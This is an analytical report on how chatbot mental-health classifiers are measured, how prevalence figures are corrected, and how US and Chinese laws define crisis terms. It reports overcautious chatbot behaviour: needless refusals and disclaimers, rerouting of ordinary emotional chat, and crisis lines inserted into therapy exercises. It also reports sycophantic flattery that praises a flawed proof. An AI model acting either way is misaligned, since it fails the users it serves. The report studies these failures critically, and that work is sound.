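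If alerts had been active on just 12 accounts and worked half the time, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 4,000. The dispute about whether alerts were active therefore greatly affects what we can conclude about the classifier from the test. It matters less to parents, and companies should measure the sensitivity of the whole system, because a parent gets no alert whether the fault lies in the classifier, the human review or the link between the accounts.

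### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI published these estimates for ChatGPT:

| Subject | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide (users: explicit signs of planning or intent; messages: also implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

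OpenAI called its estimates an initial analysis and warned that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on such low rates. It expected the numbers to change as its taxonomies, methods and users changed. It also said that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

The three groups overlap, so adding their percentages would count some people more than once. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* says the figures show that "millions" of people send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. With 800 million weekly users, each of those two groups has about 1.2 million people. Their combined total could range from about 1.2 million, if the groups are identical, to 2.4 million, if they have nobody in common.

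Most seriously, OpenAI didn't publish the sensitivity or specificity behind these estimates. It also didn't say whether 0.07% is the raw share of users its system flagged or a figure it had already corrected, for example by having people review a sample.

Platformer hoped for updated data within six months to a year, but OpenAI does not appear to have published new prevalence estimates since. Anthropic researchers have studied how often "user disempowerment" occurs, and Tangermann's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* presents their results as a count of AI psychosis. Disempowerment is a different concept, so its frequency can't be used to update OpenAI's 0.07% figure.

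### Correcting a rate for the classifier's mistakes

The classifier in the first example, with a specificity of 99%, would flag about 1.06% of users when the true rate was 0.07%. Reporting the flagged share as the prevalence would overstate it by a factor of 15. The standard correction in epidemiology is the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in two steps. The people a test flags are either real cases that it catches or non-cases that it flags by mistake:

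Observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's 0.07% is a raw flagged share, so that its system flagged 560,000 of 800 million users. The corrected number depends heavily on accuracy figures that OpenAI hasn't released:

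| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.067% | 533,000 |
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.022% | 178,000 |
| 90% | 99.93% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 99.95% | 0.040% | 320,000 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.14% | 1,120,000 |

All five rows are compatible with the same published figure. With 90% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity, about 400,000 of the 560,000 flagged users are false alarms, and the system misses 18,000 real cases. With 50% sensitivity and perfect specificity, every flagged user is a real case, and the system misses as many cases as it finds. The published figure of 560,000 could therefore be several times too high or half the true number.

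If the specificity were below 99.93%, the formula would give a negative number of people. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, which deals with antibody tests, replaces negative estimates with zero. A chatbot company would do better to treat a clearly negative estimate as a warning that the assumed accuracy is wrong for its users. The formula also can't be used when a test flags cases and non-cases equally often, because the denominator is then zero and the flags carry no information.

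*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the correction needs unbiased estimates of accuracy for the application in question. A specificity measured on a few hundred test conversations, many of them chosen because they were difficult, is not adequate for correcting a prevalence figure for 800 million people asking about everyday topics such as recipes and homework.

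Even with perfect inputs, the corrected figure estimates how many users the reference labellers would have judged to show signs of psychosis, not how many are psychotic.

### What counts as mental health use

An August 2026 article by McBain and colleagues in JAMA Network Open measured how much a prevalence figure changes when the definition changes. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarises it. A language model scored 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations on how central mental health was, whether anyone sought help, how clinical the vocabulary was and how severe the distress was. The researchers then applied two definitions to the same scores.

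The conservative definition required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 0.21% of conversations met it (about 1,300). The expansive definition required only that mental health content be present, and 4.90% met it (about 30,400). A novelist's chapter about a suicidal character could count only under the expansive definition. The second rate is 23 times the first, although both come from the same conversations and the same classifier.

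Either definition could be right for some purpose. The expansive rate is relevant to how often a chatbot has to handle the subject, and the conservative rate is relevant to how many conversations are requests for help. Neither rate is an estimate of the prevalence of psychosis. Both are based on conversations, while OpenAI's figures are based on users and messages, so the rates would be hard to compare with OpenAI's figures even if everyone agreed on the definition.

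The absolute rates are less certain than they look. Against 370 conversations coded by people, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 67%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the 4.90% flag rate with those values gives a result slightly below zero, because a 5% false alarm rate could account for every flag. But if 67% of the flags in the full collection are right and the classifier catches 87% of true cases, the true rate is about 3.8%.

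These answers conflict because positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. The three accuracy figures imply that about 10% of the 370 conversations were real positives, so the checked sample probably had a much higher share of mental health content than the full collection, and the 67% predictive value doesn't apply to the full collection. The 95% specificity is uncertain because it is based on only about 330 negatives. A specificity of 97% is well within the margin of error and would give a true rate of about 2.3%.

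epocrates therefore treats the gap between the definitions as firmer than the rates themselves. The gap isn't safe either, because false alarms may inflate the expansive count more than the conservative one. If the expansive rate were really 2.3% and the conservative rate were exact, the gap would be 11-fold. That would still be enormous, so the main finding survives.

Prevalence figures also depend on where the line falls between mental and physical health. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), 6,639 conversations were labeled "Mental Health" and another 16,618 "Health". A conversation in which someone asks why their heart races every night could fit either label.

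McBain and colleagues propose that future studies report three tiers separately: crises, requests for help framed in clinical terms, and broader emotional use. This is a good idea because crises need reliable detection, clinical requests need accurate answers and referrals, and emotional use needs attention to dependence. A single rate for "mental health use" would mostly reflect the largest tier and could hide a rise in crises.

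### OpenAI's 0.07% and Vanderbilt's 0.013%

Psychiatric News reports a 0.013% rate of AI psychosis among Vanderbilt's mental health patients. This figure is not necessarily comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%, although both are small percentages about chatbots and psychosis.

| | OpenAI | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.07% | 0.013% (28 of 215,712) |
| Population | Everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week | Patients who received mental health care at one centre |
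| Period | One week | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Definition | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | Psychosis linked to chatbot use |
| Detection | Analysis of users' messages, with undisclosed accuracy | Keyword search of medical records, then three raters |

These rates measure different things, so they don't show that AI psychosis is five times as common among ordinary ChatGPT users as among psychiatric patients. Psychosis is far more common among psychiatric patients than in the general public, and Vanderbilt's study covered more than three years, both of which should raise its rate. But the study's definition excludes psychosis unrelated to chatbots, and its detection method depends on a clinician having written "ChatGPT" or "AI" in the notes, both of which lower the rate. Nobody knows the size of these effects well enough to convert one rate into the other.

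Matching figures can also mislead. Danish researchers searched nearly 54,000 records and found 38 patients apparently harmed by chatbots, according to BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?*. If each record is one patient, the rate is 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's. But the Danish figure covers several kinds of harm, including self-harm, among people already in psychiatric care, and the match is a coincidence.

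A prevalence rate can depend heavily on the period it covers. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis in a given week, the yearly rate could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to about 3.6%, if they are different people each week. The same problem arises when Platformer sets OpenAI's weekly suicide figure beside an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. OpenAI could narrow the range of possible yearly rates by publishing how many of the users it flags one week are flagged again the next.

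### Choosing a threshold by cost

A company can tolerate many mistakes when counting cases, as long as it knows how many there are and corrects for them. If it wants to act on each flag, it has to consider how much harm each mistake does. For a single user, it has to weigh the chance that they need the response against the harm the response does if they don't. But a classifier's score is often not a true probability, so a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance. Engineers can instead compare candidate thresholds by the mistakes each one produces.

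Suppose the classifier can run at either of two thresholds on the same million users, 700 of whom are psychotic or manic:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 99% | 70 | 9,993 |
| High | 70% | 99.9% | 210 | 999 |

The low threshold finds 140 more cases but produces 8,994 more false alarms, or about 64 for each extra case. It is the better choice if missing a case is more than about 64 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would probably accept 64 unneeded helpline banners to show one to somebody who is psychotic, but far fewer would accept 64 needless calls to frightened relatives.

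About 6% of all flags at the low threshold are correct, which makes lowering the threshold look better than it is. The company is deciding whether to add the extra flags, and only 1.5% of those are correct.

The harm of missing a case is easy to overstate, because it includes only the harm that the response would have prevented, not all the harm that the illness does. Platformer points out that users can easily ignore a hotline number or a suggestion to take a break. If a banner helps one psychotic user in 50, the company has to show about 3,200 unneeded banners at the low threshold for each extra person it helps, compared with 64 if the banner helped every psychotic user who saw it. That is a much worse tradeoff, though it may still be worthwhile for a banner.

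False alarms also add up over time, since the classifier runs every week. If it wrongly flagged a random 1% of healthy users each week, about 41% of them would receive at least one false flag within a year. At 0.1% a week, about 5% would. In practice, mistakes cluster on certain users. The same novelist may trigger the classifier every week, so fewer people would be flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly. A company could reduce these repeat flags by recording that a user has already explained they are writing a novel.

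When a person has to review every flag, staffing also limits how low the threshold can be. With 800 million users, the low threshold would produce about 8.5 million flags a week and the high one about 1.2 million. Pulitzer Center reported that OpenAI's reviewers already can't keep up. In an overloaded queue, each false alarm delays help for someone who needs it.

A second automated check can shorten the queue. If it kept 90% of the real cases and removed 95% of the false alarms, the 10,623 flags per million users at the low threshold would fall to about 1,067, of which 53% would be correct. These figures are probably optimistic, because two programs tend to wrongly flag the same conversations. The company should therefore test the second check on conversations the first has flagged, including those of novelists and worried relatives, rather than on ordinary conversations.

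## Putting clinical terms into law

A company can change a bad threshold in an afternoon, but only a legislature can change a bad statute. Until it does, judges decide what the words mean, and companies bear the consequences of guessing wrong. For now, the US rules that bind companies come from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026. The tracker also follows bills in Congress, but ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

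Psychiatry's most disputed terms are mostly missing from these rules. California's two chatbot laws, New York's 2025 law on AI companions and Illinois's law on AI therapy never mention psychosis, mania or delusions. The main laws use these terms instead:

| Law | Key terms | What companies still have to work out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | "Suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" | All three terms, and "evidence-based methods" | In force; annual reports begin in July 2027 |
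| New York, AI companions | "Suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm" | Suicidal ideation, "expressions", "reasonable efforts" | In force since November 2025 |
| Illinois, AI therapy | Services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" mental health | Whether ordinary comfort is a service | In force since August 2025 |
| China, human-like AI | Emotional distress, "extreme emotional responses" | How much emotion is too much | In force since July 2026 |
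| California SB 1119, children | "Disordered eating", "credible and imminent threat", flattery | Which clinical standards apply, and what is "excessive" | Signed; main duties begin in July 2027 |
| Colorado, chatbots | Suicidal ideation, simulated "emotional dependence" | Details left to the attorney general | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| New York, children | "Unsafe AI companion features" | Several broadly worded features | Takes effect in January 2027 |

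### Suicide and self-harm in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The law defines other terms, such as "video game", but not these three. Many clinicians would count "I wish I could go to sleep and not wake up" as suicidal ideation, but a company that counted only thoughts of killing oneself could defend its reading.

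New York's law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), defines self-harm as "intentional self-injury with or without the intent to cause death". So if a woman tells a chatbot that she cuts herself to relieve stress, it must refer her to a crisis service even though she has no wish to die. But the law doesn't define suicidal ideation. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* adds that the law doesn't explain what counts as an "expression" of self-harm, or what is "reasonable" beyond making referrals.

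Both laws encourage companies to show too many banners rather than too few. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, and Californians injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but neither law penalises an unneeded referral. This incentive is sensible for banners but would be bad for calls to relatives or the police.

A small difference in scope may matter more than any clinical term, because even a perfect definition of suicidal ideation would not protect users of an exempt product. California exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A general assistant that people also confide in would be unlikely to qualify for California's exemption but might qualify for New York's. McQue (2026) reports in *How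 Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to get safety rules written to exempt some of their key products.

California's second law, SB 1119, covers children and is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is weaker. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat", it must either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct connection to a helpline, so it can comply without notifying a parent.

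The duty also applies only if the operator has predicted that a threat is imminent, a prediction clinicians make poorly. A company that never assesses whether threats are imminent never triggers this part of the law. The independent audits that SB 1119 requires may discourage companies from skipping the assessment, but the first are not due until 2029.

### Therapy, dependence and extreme emotion

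The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Because the Act regulates a service rather than relying on a diagnosis, the state doesn't have to prove that any user was ill.

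The word "improve" is broad and could cover an app that helps people sleep or a chatbot that comforts a lonely user. The Act exempts publicly available self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, but it leaves unclear whether a conversation counts as "materials". A company can reduce its legal risk by no longer calling its product therapy, even if the conversations stay the same.

The Act also forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". This apparently prevents an Illinois therapist from using software to look for suicidal thoughts in messages that patients send between sessions. New York requires companion apps to do this kind of detection. The two rules don't formally conflict, because they apply to different people, but it is odd to forbid the tool to therapists, who are best able to check its results.

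China's rules use broader emotional terms. The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued them in April 2026, citing risks that included emotional dependency and the exploitation of vulnerable users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion*. *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that platforms must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use, and that they may not generate content for minors that could "trigger extreme emotional responses". Neither summary gives a threshold for these terms.

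Extreme emotion is a poor sign of danger. A teenager may sob over a good novel without being at risk, while someone who has calmly decided to die may show little emotion. If a rule treats strong emotion as the problem, the easiest way to comply is to make the chatbot bland.

The draft Chinese rules covered AI that engages in "emotional interaction with humans", and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) questioned whether this meant companion apps or virtually all chatbots. Xinhua reports that the final rules cover "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude work assistance, education and other task-oriented uses. The narrower wording helps, although people can also confide regularly in a work assistant.

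Colorado uses "emotional dependence" in nearly the opposite sense. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) describe a duty to take reasonable measures against responses to minors that simulate emotional dependence. Read literally, this means a chatbot that pretends to need the user, for example by writing that it is lonely when she leaves. The Chinese concern is a user who needs the chatbot, and a chatbot could have many such users even if it never claims to miss anyone. A company can find simulated dependence in its own transcripts, but to identify a dependent user it has to know something about the user's life.

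### Anthropic's answer to "evidence-based methods"

SB 243 includes a one-sentence requirement to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". It doesn't specify what kind of evidence is needed, or whether "measuring" means assessing one user's thoughts or counting such thoughts across all users. A clinician might think of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, while an engineer might think of a classifier tested against labelled messages. Both readings are reasonable but lead to very different products, because the scale requires asking the user questions and the classifier doesn't.

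Anthropic has published a protocol whose title repeats the statute's three terms. Under the heading "Evidence-based Methods", it lists in-house expertise, consultation with external partners, evidence-based frameworks, and trust and safety best practices. It doesn't identify the evidence used, name a scale or framework, or give the classifier's threshold or error rates.

A regulator could use the protocol to check some things:

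| A regulator could check | A regulator could not check |
|---|---|
| Whether Anthropic has published a protocol | Which evidence it relied on |
| Whether test messages about suicide produce a banner | What share of suicidal users the classifier misses |
| Whether the banner leads to working helplines | How many banners are false alarms |
| Whether the banner also appears for fiction, as described | How often Anthropic evaluates the system, and against what standard |

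The protocol links to Anthropic's December 2025 results, but the suicide and self-harm scores there measure Claude's replies, not the classifier's accuracy. A model can reply well to a message the classifier missed, or badly to one it caught.

The statute is mostly to blame because it requires companies to publish "details" of the protocol without specifying which ones, so Anthropic may well have complied in full. A better law would require each company to name its method, define a positive case and publish the sensitivity and specificity it measured. Companies could publish error rates without revealing their detection rules, which should address any concern that disclosing the rules would help users evade them.

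### Why the annual counts won't be comparable

From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report each year how many crisis referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year. In a press release, the office of the California state senator who wrote the bill said the reports would cover "the connection between chatbot use and suicidal ideation". A count of notifications can't show that connection, because it doesn't include whether users had suicidal thoughts before they opened the app.

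Nor can it show which company's users are most at risk. Suppose two companies each have a million users, of whom 1,500 express suicidal thoughts in one conversation during the year:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal users it detects | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Other conversations it flags (fiction, worried relatives, false alarms) | 0 | 5,000 |
| Banners per flagged conversation | 1 | 3 |
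| Notifications reported | 1,000 | 19,200 |

Company B reports 19 times as many notifications, although the two groups of users are equally suicidal. It also reaches 400 more of the users who need help. A journalist who ranked the companies by notifications would wrongly conclude that Company B is less safe.

Real companies could differ in all these ways. SB 243 counts only notifications issued "pursuant to" its requirements, so Anthropic could reasonably include or leave out banners prompted by fiction or by a user's worry about someone else. The law also limits the report to the listed items, which don't include the number of users, so the state can't calculate a rate from the reports alone.

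A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly describes a version of SB 243 that would have required regular outside audits and counts of how often operators detected suicidal ideation and how often chatbots raised the subject themselves. The second count would have been especially useful because it measures the product's behaviour. The final law includes neither the counts nor the audits. Companies must measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods, but they do not have to report the result.

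Colorado could collect more informative figures than California. KSJD's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps* (2026) reported that the bill would make platforms report how often a chatbot flags suicidal or self-harm behaviour, whereas California counts referrals. The enacted law also lets the attorney general require further metrics on the "efficacy and reliability" of safeguards, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. These could include the number of users, a separate count for fiction, and each classifier's results on a shared set of test conversations. Without such a test, a rising count could mean more suicidal users, a better detector or a banner that appears more readily. California's figures will still have some use, since a company with millions of users that reports almost no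 referrals can be asked to explain why.

### When an output is "delusional"

In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies (Digital Policy Alert, *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies*). They demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and defined both terms in footnotes (Attorneys General, 2025). A sycophantic model "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for instance by flattering users, validating their doubts or urging impulsive actions. A delusional output is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including any anthropomorphic output.

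The second definition has almost nothing in common with the psychiatric one, which depends on how firmly a person holds a belief and not on whether it is false. A chatbot's output is text, so it has no conviction to test. Under the letter's definition, a wrong train time and "I'm so glad you're back" are both delusional outputs. Accurate information can also feed a delusion. If a man believes his neighbours are following him, a chatbot might correctly explain how easily they could track his phone. Whether that reply is "likely to mislead" depends on what he already believes.

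The change of meaning makes prosecutors' work much easier, because they don't have to diagnose the user and they already enforce laws against deceptive practices and defective products. If a chatbot tells a man that his flawed proof is historic, a prosecutor can call a mathematician to testify about the proof instead of a psychiatrist to testify about the man. The approach also protects people with no psychiatric history, whom the letter explicitly counts among those harmed.

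Defining "delusional" broadly can also mislead. The attorneys general's letter uses the word in both its clinical sense and the broader one, sometimes in the same sentence, as when it describes "delusional outputs" that "encouraged users' delusions". Because the word is a clinical term, a reader could easily conclude that the attorneys general have identified a cause of psychosis, when the definition in the footnote covers any false statement.

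The breadth also makes some of the letter's 16 demands hard to apply. One is that companies promptly notify users who were exposed to "potentially harmful" delusional outputs. If 2% of replies contained a falsehood and a company notified users of each one, someone who asked 20 questions a day would get a notice every two or three days and would soon ignore them. Only the words "potentially harmful" make the demand workable, but the letter doesn't define them, so companies would still face the difficult judgment of which falsehoods are potentially harmful.

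The letter is not a law, but it warned companies that inadequate safeguards might violate existing state laws and asked them to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026. The warning was credible, since eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, according to ABC News.

### Four ways to draft a rule

Legislators who want to regulate a clinical problem can define the clinical term themselves, borrow a definition from clinicians, leave the definition to an agency or profession, or regulate the product without using a clinical term.

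| Drafting choice | Clarity | Enforceability | Speed of revision | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the term in the statute | High for acts, low for states of mind | Good if the transcript contains the evidence | Slow | Companies get notice, but users live with any error |
| Borrow a clinical definition | Depends on which source applies | Often requires expert witnesses | Fast only if the law follows new editions | Companies must follow documents they don't control |
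| Delegate | Low until the rules appear | Good afterwards | Months | Companies and users can comment, but companies have more lawyers |
| Regulate a product feature | High for "claims to be human", low for "excessive praise" | Good, since the company holds the evidence | Slow, unless an agency can add features | Nobody diagnoses users, but harmless uses may suffer |

A statutory definition works well for an act such as self-injury but less well for "delusion", which psychiatrists themselves have not defined cleanly. Mistakes in a statute also take a long time to fix. California passed SB 1119 within 11 months of SB 243, which is quick for a legislature, but SB 1119's main duties begin more than 20 months after SB 243 was signed. The revision also seems to have created a gap in SB 243's protections for known minors, which include a reminder every three hours to take a break. SB 1119 deletes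 these protections without setting a separate start date for the deletion, so it should take effect in January 2027, six months before the replacement rules.

A law that borrows a clinical term leaves its meaning to clinicians, who may not have defined it precisely. SB 1119 prohibits encouraging "disordered eating, as defined by widely adopted clinical standards or guidelines". The diagnostic manuals define eating disorders such as anorexia, but "disordered eating" is a looser term that clinicians also use for people with no diagnosis. It is unclear which standard a court should consult, or whether "as defined by" also applies to self-harm and suicidal ideation, which come earlier in the same list.

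Borrowing from the DSM will become harder if the American Psychiatric Association goes ahead with its plan to update the manual continuously online. A law that followed each update would let a private association change companies' legal duties, while a law tied to one edition would gradually go out of date. Legislators also can't borrow definitions of "crisis" or "AI psychosis", because neither manual includes them.

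Delegating rules to an agency is faster than legislating them. Colorado's governor signed its chatbot law in May 2026, the attorney general's office published draft rules in August, and both were due to take effect in January 2027, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). Anyone could comment on the draft. The weakness is a lack of clinical expertise, since the office's consumer protection section wrote the rules and would need clinicians' help to set good metrics for suicidal ideation.

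Oregon instead relies on clinicians' judgment. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, the company must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot intervenes further (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Tobey, Carr and Atleson write that the only other law that refers even indirectly to clinical practice is Hawaii's, which requires "evidence-based methods", but SB 243 contains the same phrase. Oregon's wording is attractive if clinicians agree on best practice, but the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues showed poor agreement about chatbot replies. A company could probably find a reputable expert to support almost any reasonable design, so the law needs to name a body whose guidance counts as best practice.

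Regulating features avoids most of these disputes. When users are children, SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks or using excessive flattery. New York's new law prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature for children. But vague wording remains a problem. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told ABC News that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

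Feature rules can also go wrong if lawmakers don't consider the clinical problem behind them. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), a January bill with similar aims, would have stopped chatbots from using health information that a minor had shared more than 12 hours earlier. This would protect privacy, but it would also prevent a chatbot from detecting a third night without sleep, which is one of the better signs of mania. SB 1119 is more careful. It turns off long-term memory for children by default but exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

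Regulating features is the best default for what a chatbot may write, because companies can check their own product and users don't need a diagnosis to be protected. A statutory definition is worth adding for a clear act such as self-harm. Delegation suits the details of reporting, because they will need frequent revision. Laws should rarely borrow definitions from clinical documents, and when they do, they should name the document and edition.

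The biggest gap in the current feature rules is that they don't require companies to protect adults. The man with the prime numbers is an adult, so New York's ban on flattery doesn't protect him. California's would protect him only if the company avoided checking ages by giving every user the children's protections, which SB 1119 allows. The attorneys general's definition of a delusional output, though flawed, would cover a chatbot that told him his broken proof was correct.

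## Finding and correcting definitions that are too broad or too narrow

People complain when a chatbot wrongly treats them as ill, but people whom a definition misses rarely know it exists, so they rarely complain. A company that relies on feedback will therefore hear mostly that its definitions are too broad, and may keep narrowing them until someone is harmed.

### When a definition is too broad

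A definition that is too broad treats ordinary belief, grief, fiction or affection as a symptom. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, followed by interviews with 16 of them. One woman was discussing how to use a prayer in a ritual when the chatbot told her it couldn't break curses for her, which she had not asked it to do. Another user mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. After that he no longer felt it was on his side, and he wondered what would happen to the things he had told it.

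Affection for a chatbot is a harder case. Nielsen and Osler suggest that falling in love with one may even be an appropriate response, since companies design these products to create attachment. They point out that nobody diagnoses a viewer who mourns a film character. This is a good reason not to classify attachment as psychosis. But attachment can do damage without being an illness, and a chatbot, unlike a film, doesn't end after two hours.

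Nielsen and Osler also worry that users who fear being called delusional will hide their chatbot use from friends and doctors, the people most likely to notice that something is wrong. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, though there is some indirect evidence. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis, 33% of them because they feared other people would judge them. If the chatbot starts to seem judgmental too, some of these people may stop telling anyone. The sample can't show how common this fear is, because it included only people who had already chosen AI, 79% of whom were satisfied with the result.

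### The dispute over OpenAI's rerouting

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some conversations to more cautious models as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". It began testing the system later that month. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the switch could happen when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The news site The Decoder noticed that this trigger was wider. Emotional topics come up in most novels and friendships, so a user can discuss one without being in acute distress. ChatGPT switched models one message at a time, and Turley said it would tell users which model was active if they asked.

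When OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about a new model, GPT-5.1, it received more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. According to The Decoder, users reported that the system had switched models when they vented about work, described a fight in a game of Dungeons & Dragons or wrote something romantic. Some neurodivergent users who had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts now received overcautious replies to neutral statements. The Decoder warns that the forum attracts unusually engaged users. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the new safety features.

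In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, which GPT-4o users adopted to protest against the model's removal. Of the 27,560 posts that made an explicit demand, 20.85% opposed rerouting, safety restrictions or similar changes to the model's behaviour. Another 12.93% objected to stigma, such as the portrayal of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional. The posts came from 6,270 accounts in a protest movement, so these figures don't describe ChatGPT's users in general. A language model sorted the demands into categories, and Wu has not yet tested its reliability.

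The complaints also can't show how often the router was wrong. A man who says he was only venting may be right, but a clinician who read the conversation might have been worried. OpenAI could settle this by having clinicians review a random sample of rerouted messages and publishing the share that needed more careful replies, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

Some of the anger was about losing control. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied the reaction to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o and found that taking away users' choice helped turn private grievances into protest. The withdrawal was a different decision from the rerouting, but the finding suggests that ChatGPT could make an easy improvement by announcing each switch and letting the user explain that the conversation is about a game. That would make a false alarm much less annoying even if the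 trigger stayed the same.

### Crisis messages in the wrong place

Whether a referral does harm depends on the person. Tang and colleagues interviewed one user who avoided the US crisis line because she feared a visit from the police. Another, who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, had been angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that a teenager who is talking about distress for the first time may find a standard helpline message invalidating and not try again. This argument is plausible, but it is not a research finding.

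More direct evidence of misplaced crisis messages comes from therapy exercises. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress, patients deliberately relive a memory in a safe setting, and the therapist avoids soothing them too soon. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) gave four models 250 scenes from simulated sessions and had three other models judge the replies. The judges flagged 274 cases in which a reply inserted a crisis line or emergency service where it didn't belong. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for only 2, so models can avoid the mistake.

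The 274 cases appear to be individual judges' verdicts, in which case a single reply could count up to three times. Some caution is also reasonable if a chatbot can't be sure that a therapist is present. The 49 cases in which Gemini treated a memory as an ongoing emergency are harder to excuse. It told one client, who was recalling a hostage-taking, to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

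### When a definition is too narrow

A company that looks for "AI psychosis" may miss several conditions that a chatbot can make worse. Au Yeung and colleagues mention mania without psychotic symptoms, eating disorders, body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance) and reassurance-seeking in obsessive-compulsive disorder.

These conditions are easy to miss because each message can look normal. A manic user with no delusions might write ten sensible business plans in one night, and the only warning sign is the pace. A woman who is already underweight from anorexia may ask for what looks like ordinary diet advice, and a chatbot without information about her weight can't detect that the advice is dangerous.

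Compulsive reassurance-seeking is the most awkward case for safety tests. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his stove could still be on. The chatbot correctly explains why this is unlikely, and he feels better for twenty minutes, then asks again. Every reply is accurate and kind, but the standard therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder teaches patients to resist asking, because the relief is brief and strengthens the urge to ask again. A test that scores single replies would give the chatbot full marks, even though its repeated reassurance keeps the man ill.

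Some harms don't involve a diagnosis. A user may spend his savings on a business that a chatbot overpraised, or gradually stop seeing friends. Raters found no delusions in nearly half of the 185 reports of chatbot harm.

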